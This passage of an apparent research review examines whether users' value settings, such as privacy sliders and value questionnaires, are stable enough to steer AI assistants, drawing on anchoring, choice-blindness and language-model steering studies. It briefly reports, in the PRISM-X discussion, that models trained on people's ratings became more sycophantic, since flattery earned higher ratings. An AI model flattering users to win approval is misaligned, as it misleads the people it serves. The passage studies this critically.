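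The PRISM participants who rated most qualities in the eighties may have done something similar. People seem to use an importance scale to say whether a thing matters, and most of the things designers list do matter. But a system that uses the ratings as weights needs them to show how much each thing matters compared with the others. In the kidney experiment, the steadier participants' rankings were at least as close to their choices as other people's were, which at least suggests that the errors in their scores were more in the spacing than in the order.

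I would not lean heavily on the comparison between the groups.

The difference in scores was barely statistically significant, few people took part, and the learned weights themselves contain errors. Participants also reported their priorities after making hundreds of choices, so the experiment tests how well people can describe past decisions, whereas a value setting needs to predict future ones.

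### When the choice is the worse guide

Chen and colleagues, and Ellis and Huang, all judge a statement by how well it predicts what the person later prefers. That is a fair test of a forecast, but a setting is also an instruction. Alice, in the earlier example, told her assistant to refuse her requests for fast food because she expected to be tempted, so her later request didn't show that she had predicted badly. When the gap between a setting and a choice is explained by what philosophers call *weakness of will*, acting against one's own better judgement, the setting is the better guide.

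The ratings in PRISM-X probably differ from the priorities people state. When the PRISM participants wrote down how an AI should behave, factuality was one of the main themes, and hardly anyone would use a slider to ask for flattery. In PRISM-X, a language model scored the conversations from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and unearned flattery. Each extra point was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, even after the researchers controlled for length and other traits. The models trained on people's ratings had also become more sycophantic.

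This isn't proof, because a person can want answers that are both accurate and warm, and the researchers didn't check whether the people who asked for facts were the ones who rewarded flattery. But it does show that a system may learn to flatter if it treats every rating as a record of what the user values. Kirk and colleagues warn that training on such short-term judgements may work against users over months or years.

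When people state their values, they may give the answer that looks good. A user might set tolerance high because it seems respectable, then avoid every post that calls for it. Ellis and Huang note that a person's true preference may be unclear when immediate rewards influence their choices or a wish to seem respectable influences their statements. People may also not know what influences their judgements. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people explain their judgements largely by theories about what ought to have mattered, and such theories are sometimes wrong.

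Or the gap may come from poor measurement rather than a flaw in what people state or choose. Errors in measuring stated priorities would make the link that Chen and colleagues were looking for appear weaker. If those priorities had a reliability of 0.66, like the moral dilemmas discussed earlier, a true γ of 0.14 would appear as 0.09. Errors in the weights inferred from people's choices can be far larger. A system that replaced a user's slider with weights learned from half a dozen conversations would be replacing a rough measurement with a nearly random one.

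Different measures of what people choose also disagree with one another. In PRISM-X, participants' ratings and the prices they said they would pay identified the same favourite model 72% of the time. Measures of behaviour, such as which model a person wrote to first or how much they wrote to it, matched these explicit judgements only about 30 to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four models. A company that learns from clicks could therefore reach different conclusions about a user's "revealed preferences" than one that learns from ratings.

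Users tend to prefer being asked what they want. PRISM-X participants rated six ways of personalizing an AI on usefulness, comfort and how much control they kept. Written instructions scored highest, at about 76 out of 100. Personalizing from ratings of answers scored 3 points lower, and from full chat histories 12 points lower. This preference is a reason to give people's statements some authority even where they predict choices badly, since people can hardly consent to an instruction that a system has inferred without telling them. The reason is weaker when the setting affects somebody else.

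If designers don't specify whether an agent should follow a person's choices or the instructions when the two conflict, the result depends on the model. Ellis and Huang also gave agents both, and looked at the cases in which they pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. The same user with the same settings could therefore get different decisions from different companies' models.

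That may not matter much for a lottery. But in the Swedish experiment on medical projects, most people who had valued women and men equally then chose the project that treated women. An agent that learned from those choices would predict its users very well, but it would favour women on behalf of people who had just valued both sexes equally.

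## Whether there is a settled value behind the answer

A disagreement between a user's slider setting and their choices shows that one of the two is wrong only if the user had a settled value before anyone asked (premise 6). By comparison, a thermometer that reads 37 degrees and then 39 a moment later must be faulty, because the patient has only one temperature. If the user had no settled value, a better slider would not show which answer was right.

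### Measured, constructed or discovered

Slovic opens his review with a joke about three baseball umpires, which Tversky and Thaler had used to illustrate different theories of value. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them.

The first umpire's attitude resembles the *measurement view*, which holds that people have values much as they have a body temperature, and report them with some error. Much of the evidence on stability fits this view. For example, Israeli students' scores for tradition were quite steady over two weeks, so something about them must have stayed the same. The view can also explain the effects of wording and starting points as biases. But when two ways of asking give different answers, researchers have no trusted reference to show which one is biased.

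On Slovic's *construction view*, people facing a complex or unfamiliar decision have no master list of preferences to consult, so they form a preference while answering. They may start from a number on the page and adjust it, favour the option that is better on the most important point, or ignore whatever the options have in common. Different questions encourage different strategies, which would explain why preference reversals mostly go in a predictable direction. A constructed preference can still be a good one. Slovic quotes his argument from an earlier paper that people who elicit values should work like architects building something defensible rather than archaeologists uncovering what is already there.

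In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott proposed the *discovery view*, which holds that people have stable preferences but may need practice to find them. As Sugden (2024) explains in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Plott accepted that biases affect behaviour in unfamiliar tasks, but expected incentives and experience to lead people to choose what they really prefer. For example, someone who has never eaten a mango can't say what one is worth to them, but probably could after eating ten.

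The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a middle ground in *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), in which people may hold a few basic values and have to work out what these imply for each new question. He expected them to have ready answers on topics they know well, have a stake in and have heard others discuss, especially when there are only a few similar consequences to compare. Somebody can care about privacy and friendship without having a view on whether an AI assistant should read a friend's messages to suggest a birthday present. They would have to work out an answer, and might reach a different one on another day.

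### Defending the opposite answer

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a magic trick to test how firmly people hold the moral positions they mark on a form. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

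Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and uncovered a version of the text in which two statements were reversed. A participant who had marked 9 for forbidding the surveillance would turn back to find the 9 beside a statement in favour of permitting it. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, including the two reversed ones.

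Participants failed to correct just over half of the reversals, even when the researchers counted corrections that people claimed only after being told about the trick. Overall, 69% of participants missed at least one. Three raters who did not know what participants had marked judged the transcripts and agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original position at least once. The reversals that these participants missed moved their position by an average of 4.4 points on a scale that spans 8, so they had not started out neutral.

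Hall and colleagues discuss two ways to explain this away. One is that an attitude isn't real if the person will defend the opposite a few minutes later, but then about half of the Swedish population would have no real views on the most prominent moral issues of the day. The other is that the scale failed to capture people's true attitudes, but people argued quite convincingly for their reversed positions, and those with stronger reversed ratings gave stronger arguments.

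A third explanation is that people can miss a reversal and still hold a value. Some reversals changed only one word, such as "forbidden" to "permitted", and people don't expect printed statements to change. Participants may have trusted their own pen mark, concluded that they must have agreed, and given the best reasons they could think of. Most people can think of reasons on both sides of the surveillance question. The researchers made corrections easy by setting no time limit and staying neutral. But they didn't reverse any plain facts, such as where a participant grew up, so we can't tell how many misses were due to inattention. People may also register more than they report, which *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* calls unconscious detection.

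People were more likely to notice a reversal when their rating was more extreme. The correlation between extremity and detection was 0.25 for principles and 0.45 for current issues, although extreme ratings also moved further when reversed, which may have made the change easier to spot. Even when participants had marked 1 or 9, they missed 31% of the reversals. People who said they had strong moral opinions noticed no more reversals than others. Politically active participants noticed more reversals in statements about current issues than in those about abstract principles. That fits Fischhoff's view that people have firmer answers to questions they have already dealt with, though it is only one comparison within a small experiment.

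These results also make it risky to show users their stored settings and ask them to confirm. A user might approve a wrong number and give sensible reasons for it. Approving it could also change what they want. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people in similar experiments came to like the option they had been wrongly told they chose.

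### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

In the best-known experiment in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, students first said whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. They had a real chance of buying one of the products, under rules that made it best to answer honestly.

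The table shows the average maximum price for four of the products, with the students divided into five equal groups by those two digits.

| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 |
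| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

The students with the highest numbers offered about three times as much as those with the lowest, but every group valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. The ratios were also fairly steady, with each group valuing the keyboard at 1.6 to 2.3 times as much as the trackball. Ariely and colleagues call this combination *coherent arbitrariness*. They suggest that people start with only a range of acceptable prices, such as $5 to $30 for the average wine. A student who happens to accept $25 then has to price the rare wine above that to be consistent.

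The students might have lacked information about the products, so the researchers ran further experiments with an unpleasant noise that participants had already heard. In one, 90 students turned the first three digits of their social security numbers into a price and considered whether they would listen again for that amount. Those with lower numbers later asked for $3.55 on average, and those with higher numbers asked for $5.76. But when they ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, their social security numbers had no detectable effect on where they placed it. They seem to have had a fairly stable sense of how annoying the noise was compared with other things, but not of how much they would need to be paid to hear it.

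The effect also appears when no money is involved. In another experiment, 59 people chose between the noise and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. People who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162. Both groups accepted more noise to avoid a larger drink.

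Later research suggests that the effect is real but smaller than it appears in the table, which is unsurprising because each row represents only 11 students. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) found clear effects in new replications with 392 people. It concluded that the effect is robust but varies in size, and could not explain the variation by differences in procedure. *Anchoring in economics*, by Maniadis and his co-authors, combined 53 studies and found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early research. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports that the effect shrinks or disappears when the first number is random, as it nearly was in the social security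 experiments.

A slider from 0 to 100 may be more vulnerable than a price because people know roughly what else a dollar could buy, while a point on a slider can't be exchanged for anything. Ariely and colleagues note in a footnote that if they had asked for ratings in undefined "points", finding arbitrary levels would have been too predictable to be interesting.

Arbitrary levels do no harm in the feed system because only the proportions between the sliders affect the order of posts. If a high starting number leads a user to set caring to 1 and tradition to 0.5, instead of 0.5 and 0.25, every post's total doubles and the order stays the same. But when a single slider sets privacy against helpfulness, its level determines the trade-off. Privacy counts for two thirds as much as helpfulness at 40, and one and a half times as much at 60.

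### What practice can settle

If people discover their preferences through experience, the influence of an arbitrary number should fade. In another of the noise experiments, 132 people named their price nine times and heard the noise again whenever the computer's offer was high enough. Those who had first considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. The gap did not shrink significantly over the nine rounds.

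Markets didn't remove the effect either. When 53 students bid against each other in small groups to be paid for hearing the noise, the bids within each group moved closer together, but groups that had started from different numbers settled at different levels. The average payment was 59 cents for groups that started high and 8 cents for those that started low. Someone who saw only one group could easily have mistaken its agreement for evidence that the students had discovered what the noise was worth to them.

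Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that the results of a reported failure to replicate this research were entirely consistent with the original. A fairer objection is that nine rounds in 25 minutes are not much experience. But Sugden and his colleagues also tested Plott's idea by paying people for repeated decisions, and found that violations of the standard theory of rational choice often persisted. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected to the idea itself, saying that Plott assumed people were rational underneath and used psychology only to explain their mistakes. He compared this to studying optical illusions while taking accurate vision for granted.

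People may try something and still not know whether they like it. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely and colleagues report three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

Repeated answers can also agree because people remember the first one. In a further noise experiment, 44 people considered offers of 10, 50 and 90 cents to listen to three different sounds, in rising or falling order. For the last sound, those who had started at 90 cents and just considered 10 asked for 63 cents on average, while those who had started at 10 and just considered 90 asked for 45. The first number had more influence than the latest one. A user who gives the same setting every week may likewise be repeating an answer that once depended on where the slider's handle started, so a setting could satisfy premise 4 while premise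 6 was false.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, by contrast, argue that people whose moral judgments change for no reason seem to lack stable underlying values. They exclude changes that people make for good reasons, since philosophers would hope that people revise their judgments after hearing an argument. Their argument is sound if the judgments themselves change, but random errors in recording a stable judgment would look much the same.

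Kahneman later defended a more modest idea than Plott's. In e-mails to Sugden in 2015, he suggested that people who give conflicting answers can sometimes tell which one better expresses their "true self". For example, some people said they would not replace a lost theatre ticket, then realized that they would still buy one after losing the same amount in cash, and changed their first answer. People who were asked about the lost cash first said they would buy a ticket in both cases. But when he showed people their conflicting answers about lives saved and lives lost, neither answer seemed truer to them. Kahneman admitted that these observations were informal, and Sugden doubts that people have a true self with a consistent view of such matters. Still, a person could plausibly have a settled answer to one question and none to another.

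### A question about torture and a question about privacy

Suppose a form asks users to rate how wrong it is to torture someone for amusement, from 0 to 100. Every theory predicts a stable answer. On the measurement view, users have a strong conviction, and errors are too small to hide it. If the typical error is about 12 points, as in the earlier example, a user whose average answer is 95 would answer below 50 less than once in ten thousand times. On the construction view, users have to form an answer, but every consideration supports the same one, so they reach it however the designer asks. On the discovery view, users have had years of practice judging cruelty. On Fischhoff's view, the question is directly about a basic value, so users have nothing to work out.

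None of the experiments on stability asked this question, but the results for easy cases support the prediction. In the kidney experiment, people almost always gave their usual answer on the easy pairs. Answers about torture aren't necessarily stable, though. If the form asked whether the police may torture a suspect to find a bomb, many users would have to weigh cruelty against saving lives, and their answers might depend heavily on the details.

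Now suppose the same user weighs privacy against helpfulness on a slider, where 0 means that only helpfulness counts and 100 that only privacy does. The user cares about both, but has probably never expressed their relative importance as a number. It's also unclear whether the number applies to reading a calendar, searching private messages or keeping a record of medical questions. If the user's average answer is 55 and the typical error is again 12 points, about one answer in three will fall below 50 and so put helpfulness first.

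On the measurement view, this user has a true weight for privacy, and more questions would reveal it. But the user may weigh privacy differently for a calendar than for medical records, and a precise average of those answers could fail to describe what the user wants in either case. On the construction view, there may be no weight until the user moves the slider, and the slider's starting position, its label or an example beside it could help create one.

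The discovery view is more hopeful, since the user could try several settings and see which works best. *Preference Discovery* describes how people may not know their tastes until they have experienced the options. However, an unhelpful reply annoys the user at once, while the harm from sharing too much may come years later or never become visible. A user who adjusts the slider after each bad experience would probably drift towards helpfulness, but this wouldn't necessarily mean that they care less about privacy.

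Fischhoff's account fits this case best. The user may know that they don't want strangers to learn about their illness and that they would happily share a shopping list. Those answers are more likely to stay the same than a choice between 55 and 65 on a slider, because they follow fairly directly from what the user already cares about.

### Whether values are weights at all

A deeper objection to the slider is that values may be reasons rather than amounts. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences fail to capture much of what values mean, and that a single scale of utility ignores the possibility that some values have no common measure. Valuing honesty, for example, involves understanding which considerations matter and why, and a weight of 70 leaves that out. The psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, similarly suggested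 in 1991 that people have many goals that can't be reduced to one another, and that they solve problems without maximizing any quantity.

A small example shows what a weight can miss. Suppose an assistant reads private material whenever

(100 − *x*) × benefit > *x* × privacy loss,

where *x* is the slider position. Reading the user's health records to check a new medicine has a benefit of 8 and a privacy loss of 6, so the assistant will do it if *x* is below about 57. Reading messages from the user's partner to choose a gift has a benefit of 4 and a loss of 2, so the assistant will do it if *x* is below about 67. A user who wants the assistant to read the records but not the messages has no setting that produces this result. It would have to be below 57 and above 67.

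The user has a coherent reason that the slider can't express. The messages belong partly to the partner, who never agreed to let an assistant read them. A designer could solve this case by adding a separate weight for other people's privacy, but the next exception might need another weight, and the designer would have to understand the user's reasons to know which one to add.

A number can also fail to represent what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls a *hard choice*, in which neither option is better but they aren't exactly equal either. Lang (2025) uses this idea in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*. If two careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in one should settle the matter, but in a hard choice it doesn't, because the person can still see good reasons for both. Chang says that such options are *on a par*, and that the person has to commit to one of them. A slider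 has no position for options on a par, because setting it to 50 would mean that the values count equally, so even a tiny advantage on one side would decide the case.

However, an AI system has to act even when values have no common measure. The assistant either reads the messages or doesn't, and refusing to trade privacy for anything also settles the trade-off. Consistent weights can also prevent needless loss of privacy. Suppose the assistant reads the user's diary to save them an hour, but refuses to read a shopping list that would save just as much time. It could have given the same help while exposing less private information. Ranking the two documents by how private they are is enough to avoid that mistake, but an assistant that makes hundreds of decisions about different amounts of time and exposure needs something close to a fixed rate of exchange between them.

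This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban weights from AI systems, but it doesn't support premise 6, because it gives the assistant a reason to use a number without showing that the user's values determine one. Those values may clearly rule out setting a slider to 10 or 95 but leave everything between 45 and 70 open. If the slider ends up at 60, they explain why it isn't at 10, but they may not explain why it isn't at 50.

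## What an AI system can do with an uncertain setting

Any setting between 45 and 70 may fit a user's values, but the user can save only one number, and the AI system has to act on it. In the social media feed and the self-driving car, a formula turns that number into a decision, so a designer can calculate what a setting will do. A language model has no such formula, so the designer has to write the setting into the prompt or intervene while the model produces its answer. Some of these methods make the answers match the setting much more closely than others.

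### How a number steers a language model

A system can easily put the setting into the prompt by adding a line such as "formality: 2/7" before the user's request, which the model treats like any other instruction. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* by having a second language model rate the answers from 1 to 7 on qualities such as formality. Raising the number in the prompt by one point raised the rating by only 0.32 points on average.

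Zhang and colleagues did better by changing the probabilities with which the model picks each word. Their system calculates those probabilities twice, with and without a preference such as "funny", and uses the slider to scale the difference. If "hilarious" has a probability of 1% without the preference and 4% with it, the preference makes the word four times as likely. A slider value of 2 then multiplies the 1% by 4², or 16, and a value of 0.5 doubles it. The system then rescales all the probabilities so they add up to 1. Moving this slider up one step raised the rating by 0.61 of a step. The rating model agreed only moderately with human raters, so both figures are rough.

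Yuan and colleagues intervene earlier, before the model has produced any word probabilities. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates long lists of numbers. Their method for weighing utilitarianism against deontology has four steps:

1. Find the layers in which the same components contribute to both kinds of reasoning before the processing splits into separate branches.
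2. Block one branch at a time while the model answers thousands of moral dilemmas, and record the layers' numbers.
3. Use the recordings to calculate one direction of change that marks utilitarian reasoning and another that marks deontological reasoning.
4. As the model writes, measure how far its current numbers point in each direction, and make the smallest change that brings the two scores into line with the weights.

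The last step requires that

deontological score − utilitarian score = ln(deontological weight ÷ utilitarian weight).

Equal weights require equal scores. If utilitarianism has a weight of 0.6, its score must be 0.41 higher than the other score, and at a weight of 0.9 it must be 2.20 higher.

The researchers compared this method with weights written into the prompt, using 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Each answer contained the words "From a", and the researchers recorded how likely the model was to continue with "utilitarian" rather than "deontological". The table shows the average probability for two models, in percent. With perfect control, these averages would match the first column.

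| Utilitarian weight | Llama, prompt | Llama, internal change | Vicuna, prompt | Vicuna, internal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| 70 | 91 | 72 | 99 | 77 |
| 60 | 76 | 62 | 99 | 57 |
| 50 | 37 | 51 | 89 | 52 |
| 40 | 10 | 41 | 75 | 42 |
| 30 | 3 | 29 | 44 | 32 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0 |

With the weights in the prompt, Llama's behavior changed abruptly rather than gradually. Lowering the weight from 90 to 70 made little difference, but lowering it from 60 to 40 cut the figure from 76% to 10%. Vicuna stayed mostly utilitarian until the weight fell below 40. Both models date from 2023, so newer ones may follow such numbers better.

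The internal change tracked the weights far more closely, but the figures only show how the model labelled its reasoning. At a weight of 60, Llama called about six answers in ten utilitarian and the other four deontological. A user who cares slightly more about consequences than duties might prefer every answer to weigh both, rather than have most answers argue from consequences and the rest from duties. The experiment also didn't test what happens when a user's answer varies from week to week.

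### Settings built from a questionnaire

A system can work out a user's values from several answers instead of relying on one slider. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, started from 959 Americans' answers to the 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire and selected 152 people with very different values. For each request, a language model scores the relevance of each of the 19 values as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies each relevance score by how far the user's score for that value is above or below their own average, then steers the answer towards the two values with the highest products.

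Suppose a user asks whether to leave the family business. Their scores are 1.2 for tradition, 0.4 for security and −0.8 for pleasure, and the relevance of these values to the question is 1, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying each score by its relevance gives 1.2, 0.2 and −0.8, so the system tells the model to favour tradition and security and to give pleasure less weight. In a sample of real chatbot conversations, a quarter of the requests for personal advice involved this kind of conflict between values.

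Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that a model's answers matched a user's values better when it was given two relevant values than when it was given the whole profile. They measured how well the order of values in an answer matched the user's own order. The average correlation was 0.13 without personalization, 0.29 with the full profile in the prompt and 0.37 with the two values. It rose to 0.52 when they also trained a small addition to the model for each value, though a language model then rated the reasoning 3.4 out of 5, down from 4.0.

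Human readers noticed a much smaller difference. When 51 people rated answers from 1 to 6, the selected values scored 4.62 in the personalized answers and 4.44 in the ordinary ones. They saw only answers steered through the prompt, so they might have noticed more with the stronger method.

Selecting two values also makes the system sensitive to small errors. If a user scores 0.50 on caring, 0.45 on tradition and 0.40 on security, and all three are fully relevant, the system leaves out security because of a difference of 0.05. The same person might have put security second a week later. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not test this, because they treated values as stable and used one completed questionnaire per person.

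*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) takes account of uncertainty more directly. Its system summarizes a person's answers as 32 numbers, each with an estimate of its uncertainty. A second program converts these numbers into a change in a language model's internal activity. The system also uses the uncertainty to choose the next question, picking the one that is expected to reveal most about how the person would answer other questions. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal less than a set fraction of what the first was expected to reveal.

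Xu and colleagues tested this with 848 British and American respondents to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics and trust. The system stopped after an average of 8.1 of the 131 questions and achieved 93.5% of the gain in accuracy from using all of a person's answers. On a smaller survey of Americans' opinions and beliefs about the world, it used about a quarter of the questions and achieved 62.5% of the gain.

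However, VISTA uses its uncertainty only to decide which questions to ask and when to stop. It steers using only its best estimate, and when the model chooses between fixed answers, the steering is equally strong for every user. The system steers someone who has answered two questions as firmly as someone who has answered a hundred. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they use the uncertainty only partially, and suggest adjusting the strength of the steering to match it.

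They also scored VISTA on other answers from the same survey, not on later answers to the same questions. If a respondent felt unusually strict that day, the mood could affect both the answers VISTA used and those it had to predict. The predictions would then look accurate even if the person answered differently a week later.

A system could also infer values without a questionnaire. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with a bot for a month and used a language model to predict their answers to Schwartz's questionnaire. The predictions agreed moderately with people's own answers, but overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. More chats might not correct such a bias. Thirteen participants still left the study convinced that AI can understand human values, so a user's confidence in an inferred profile is weak evidence that it is right.

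### What a wrong setting costs

Suppose an assistant reads private messages to give better help, but only if the user's weight for privacy is below 0.50. A user's true weight, or average answer, is 0.60. The setting has a standard error of 0.117, as in the earlier example of a slider with a reliability of 0.66. The threshold is therefore

(0.60 − 0.50) ÷ 0.117 = 0.85

standard errors below the user's average. If the errors follow a bell curve, the setting falls below 0.50 about 20% of the time, and the assistant then reads messages that this user would want it to leave alone.

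Averaging three independent settings reduces the standard error to 0.117 ÷ √3, or 0.068. That puts the threshold 1.48 standard errors away and lowers the risk of a wrong verdict to about 7%. Averaging would not remove a bias shared by all three settings, such as the pull of a slider's starting point. The table shows how often the assistant would misjudge this user if such a bias lowered every setting.

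| Settings averaged | No shared bias | Every setting 0.03 too low | Every setting 0.12 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 27% | 57% |
| 3 | 7% | 15% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 3% | 71% |

With a bias of 0.03, about the average shift from dragging a slider, an assistant with ten settings would still nearly always get the right verdict. The larger bias, comparable to the shifts in moral ratings after people talked with a persuasive chatbot, moves the average answer to 0.48. That is on the wrong side of the threshold, so asking more questions only makes the assistant more consistently wrong.

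The loss from a wrong verdict also depends on how far the user's true weight is from the threshold. Suppose reading the messages adds 10 points of help and takes away 10 points of privacy. For a user whose true weight on privacy is 0.60, the help is worth 4 points and the lost privacy 6, so reading them by mistake loses 2 points. With a 20% chance of error, the average loss is 0.4 points. At a true weight of 0.52, the assistant errs 43% of the time, but each mistake loses only 0.4 points, so the average loss is 0.17. At 0.80, a mistake would lose 6 points but almost never happens.

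Users close to the threshold therefore get the wrong verdict most often, but lose the least from it by their own values. This is a good reason not to worry much about noise in settings that affect only the user. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car, who loses just as much whether the passenger's true preference weight was near the threshold or far from it.

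### Better controls and better questions

Designers can easily remove some of the error by replacing the preset slider with an empty line that the user clicks. People place known answers more accurately this way, and clicking avoids the bias that dragging introduces. The experimental evidence is strong, but the benefit is limited because most of the error has other causes. If the standard error of 0.117 includes the scatter measured for sliders, switching to clicks would reduce it to about 0.111, and the assistant would misjudge the user in the example 18 or 19% of the time instead of 20%.

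Repeating the question can help much more, provided the errors are independent. Someone who answers three times in one sitting will probably be in the same mood each time and remember their first answer. If the errors in any two answers have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three answers reduces the risk only to 15%, compared with 7% if the errors are independent. Leaving a few days between repeats should help, though people may still remember what they said.

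Varying the questions makes it harder to copy an earlier answer and exposes biases that a single format would hide. If the slider gives privacy 0.60 but the user's choices in concrete cases imply 0.40, the designer knows that the method matters, but the average of 0.50 isn't necessarily closer to what the user wants. The experiments on preference reversals show that different formats produce different answers, but they don't show which answer is right, so a system that finds a large difference should ask the user about it instead of averaging the answers.

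Another remedy is to show users what a setting would do before they save it. A privacy slider could show that at 60 the assistant would read a calendar to plan a trip but not a partner's messages to choose a gift. The best evidence for such previews comes from a study of writing style. In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) gave 16 people sliders that changed the tone of a draft, with sample text for each end, a display of the changes and a reset button. Participants reported less mental effort and frustration than when they could only type instructions. Fifteen said they would not have thought to request the same changes in a prompt.

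The examples may have helped these writers recognize what they already wanted, or may have led them to want something new. This hardly matters for tone, but for a moral setting the choice of examples could sway the answer. A person might set privacy very differently after seeing an example about a partner's secrets than after seeing one about a shared shopping list. A fair preview would need examples on both sides of the threshold.

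Choosing between examples doesn't guarantee an accurate setting either. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025) had 14 people use a chatbot for tasks such as finding gifts and restaurants. In one version, participants first chose between pairs of answers, and the system used their choices to set a preference, for instance between budget and luxury. The system gave one participant a strong budget setting (−75 on a scale from −100 to 100), and they had to keep asking for more luxurious gifts.

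In this version, the chatbot's recommendations had a correlation of 0.59 with participants' self-rated preferences, compared with 0.46 for a slider. But the setting itself was almost uncorrelated with what the chatbot recommended (0.04), and some of the match probably came from what people typed during the conversation. The study also had too few participants for the difference between 0.59 and 0.46 to be good evidence that either control is better.

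The system can also ask the user only when an error in the setting could change the verdict. For example, it could ask for confirmation whenever the privacy setting is between 0.40 and 0.60. For the user with a true weight of 0.60, this would catch about 15 of every 20 wrong settings, since only about 4% of all settings would fall below 0.40. The assistant would have to ask in about 46% of cases, so the rule suits decisions important enough to justify the interruption.

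The user's reply can be wrong too. In the kidney experiment, people departed from their usual answer to the closer questions about 14% of the time. If the user's reply went against their true weight 14% of the time, the total risk would fall from 20% to about 11%. That would be a useful improvement, but nobody seems to have tested such a rule with moral settings.

The designer must also know at what setting the verdict changes. This is easy to calculate in a formula, but when the weights were in the prompt, the point differed between models. Llama's verdict changed between 60 and 50, and Vicuna's between 40 and 30. A designer who assumed a threshold of 50 for both would often ask Vicuna's users the wrong follow-up questions. Before using the rule, the designer would have to run the model on many cases at different settings to find where its answers change.

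### The case against adaptive questions

VISTA's questions are *adaptive*, meaning each one depends on the answers so far. This saves time if the earlier answers are a good guide to what the person values now. In 2024, a year before the larger kidney experiment appeared, *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, by Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, examined what happens when they aren't.

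Keswani and colleagues simulated people who choose between pairs of cases by adding up weighted features, such as a patient's age and number of dependents. They estimated the weights from up to 50 answers, using two adaptive methods and one that picked questions at random, and then tested the estimates on 1,000 new comparisons.

The adaptive methods learned faster than random questions as long as the simulated person's weights stayed the same. After 10, 20 or 30 answers, the researchers changed the weights, sometimes completely and sometimes by making the person rely on a single feature. The adaptive methods tended to recover more slowly when the change came later. With five features, the better adaptive method overtook random questions within 20 comparisons, even after a complete change. With ten features and a complete change, neither adaptive method did better than random questions, and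 sometimes they did worse. They were still choosing questions that suited the person's old values.

The better adaptive method's advantage also depended on the kind of noise. The method kept its advantage when the simulated people had fixed weights but sometimes made mistakes in applying them, and mostly lost it when the weights themselves varied from one question to the next. Real people may show either kind of noise or both. In the kidney experiments, participants' apparent weights differed between sessions by more than a fixed rule would explain, so adaptive questions may not work as well with moral choices as with simpler preferences.

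Adaptive methods also lost much of their advantage when the system assumed the wrong kind of reasoning. Some simulated people followed if-then rules, for instance considering whether a patient was over 50 but not the patient's exact age. Others used features that the system didn't have access to. A system that only adds up weighted factors might have the same problem with a real user who refuses to let an assistant read a partner's messages, whatever the benefit.

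VISTA's good results don't settle this dispute, because Xu and colleagues used answers that people had already given to a full survey. Their system revealed those answers one by one in an order it chose. The respondents never experienced that order, so it couldn't influence them, and their recorded answers couldn't change from one question to the next. The results show that a few well-chosen answers can predict many others, but not that people would give the same answers if the system asked them those questions first.

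Keswani and colleagues' evidence is also limited because they simulated every person and chose how unstable to make them. They suggest giving old answers less weight or discarding the first few, but a designer needs to know in advance what kind of instability to expect. As a simple precaution, the system could ask some randomly chosen questions and check whether the weights it has learned predict the answers. If they don't, its profile of the person may be unreliable, and so may its choice of further questions.

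### When users can correct the result

The best defence of a simple slider is that it can work even if these problems remain unsolved. Users don't need a stable value if the slider is responsive and they can see the result of a setting and correct it. Similarly, someone adjusting a shower doesn't need a stable opinion about the right temperature in degrees. They turn the tap until the water feels right, and turn it again if it gets too hot.

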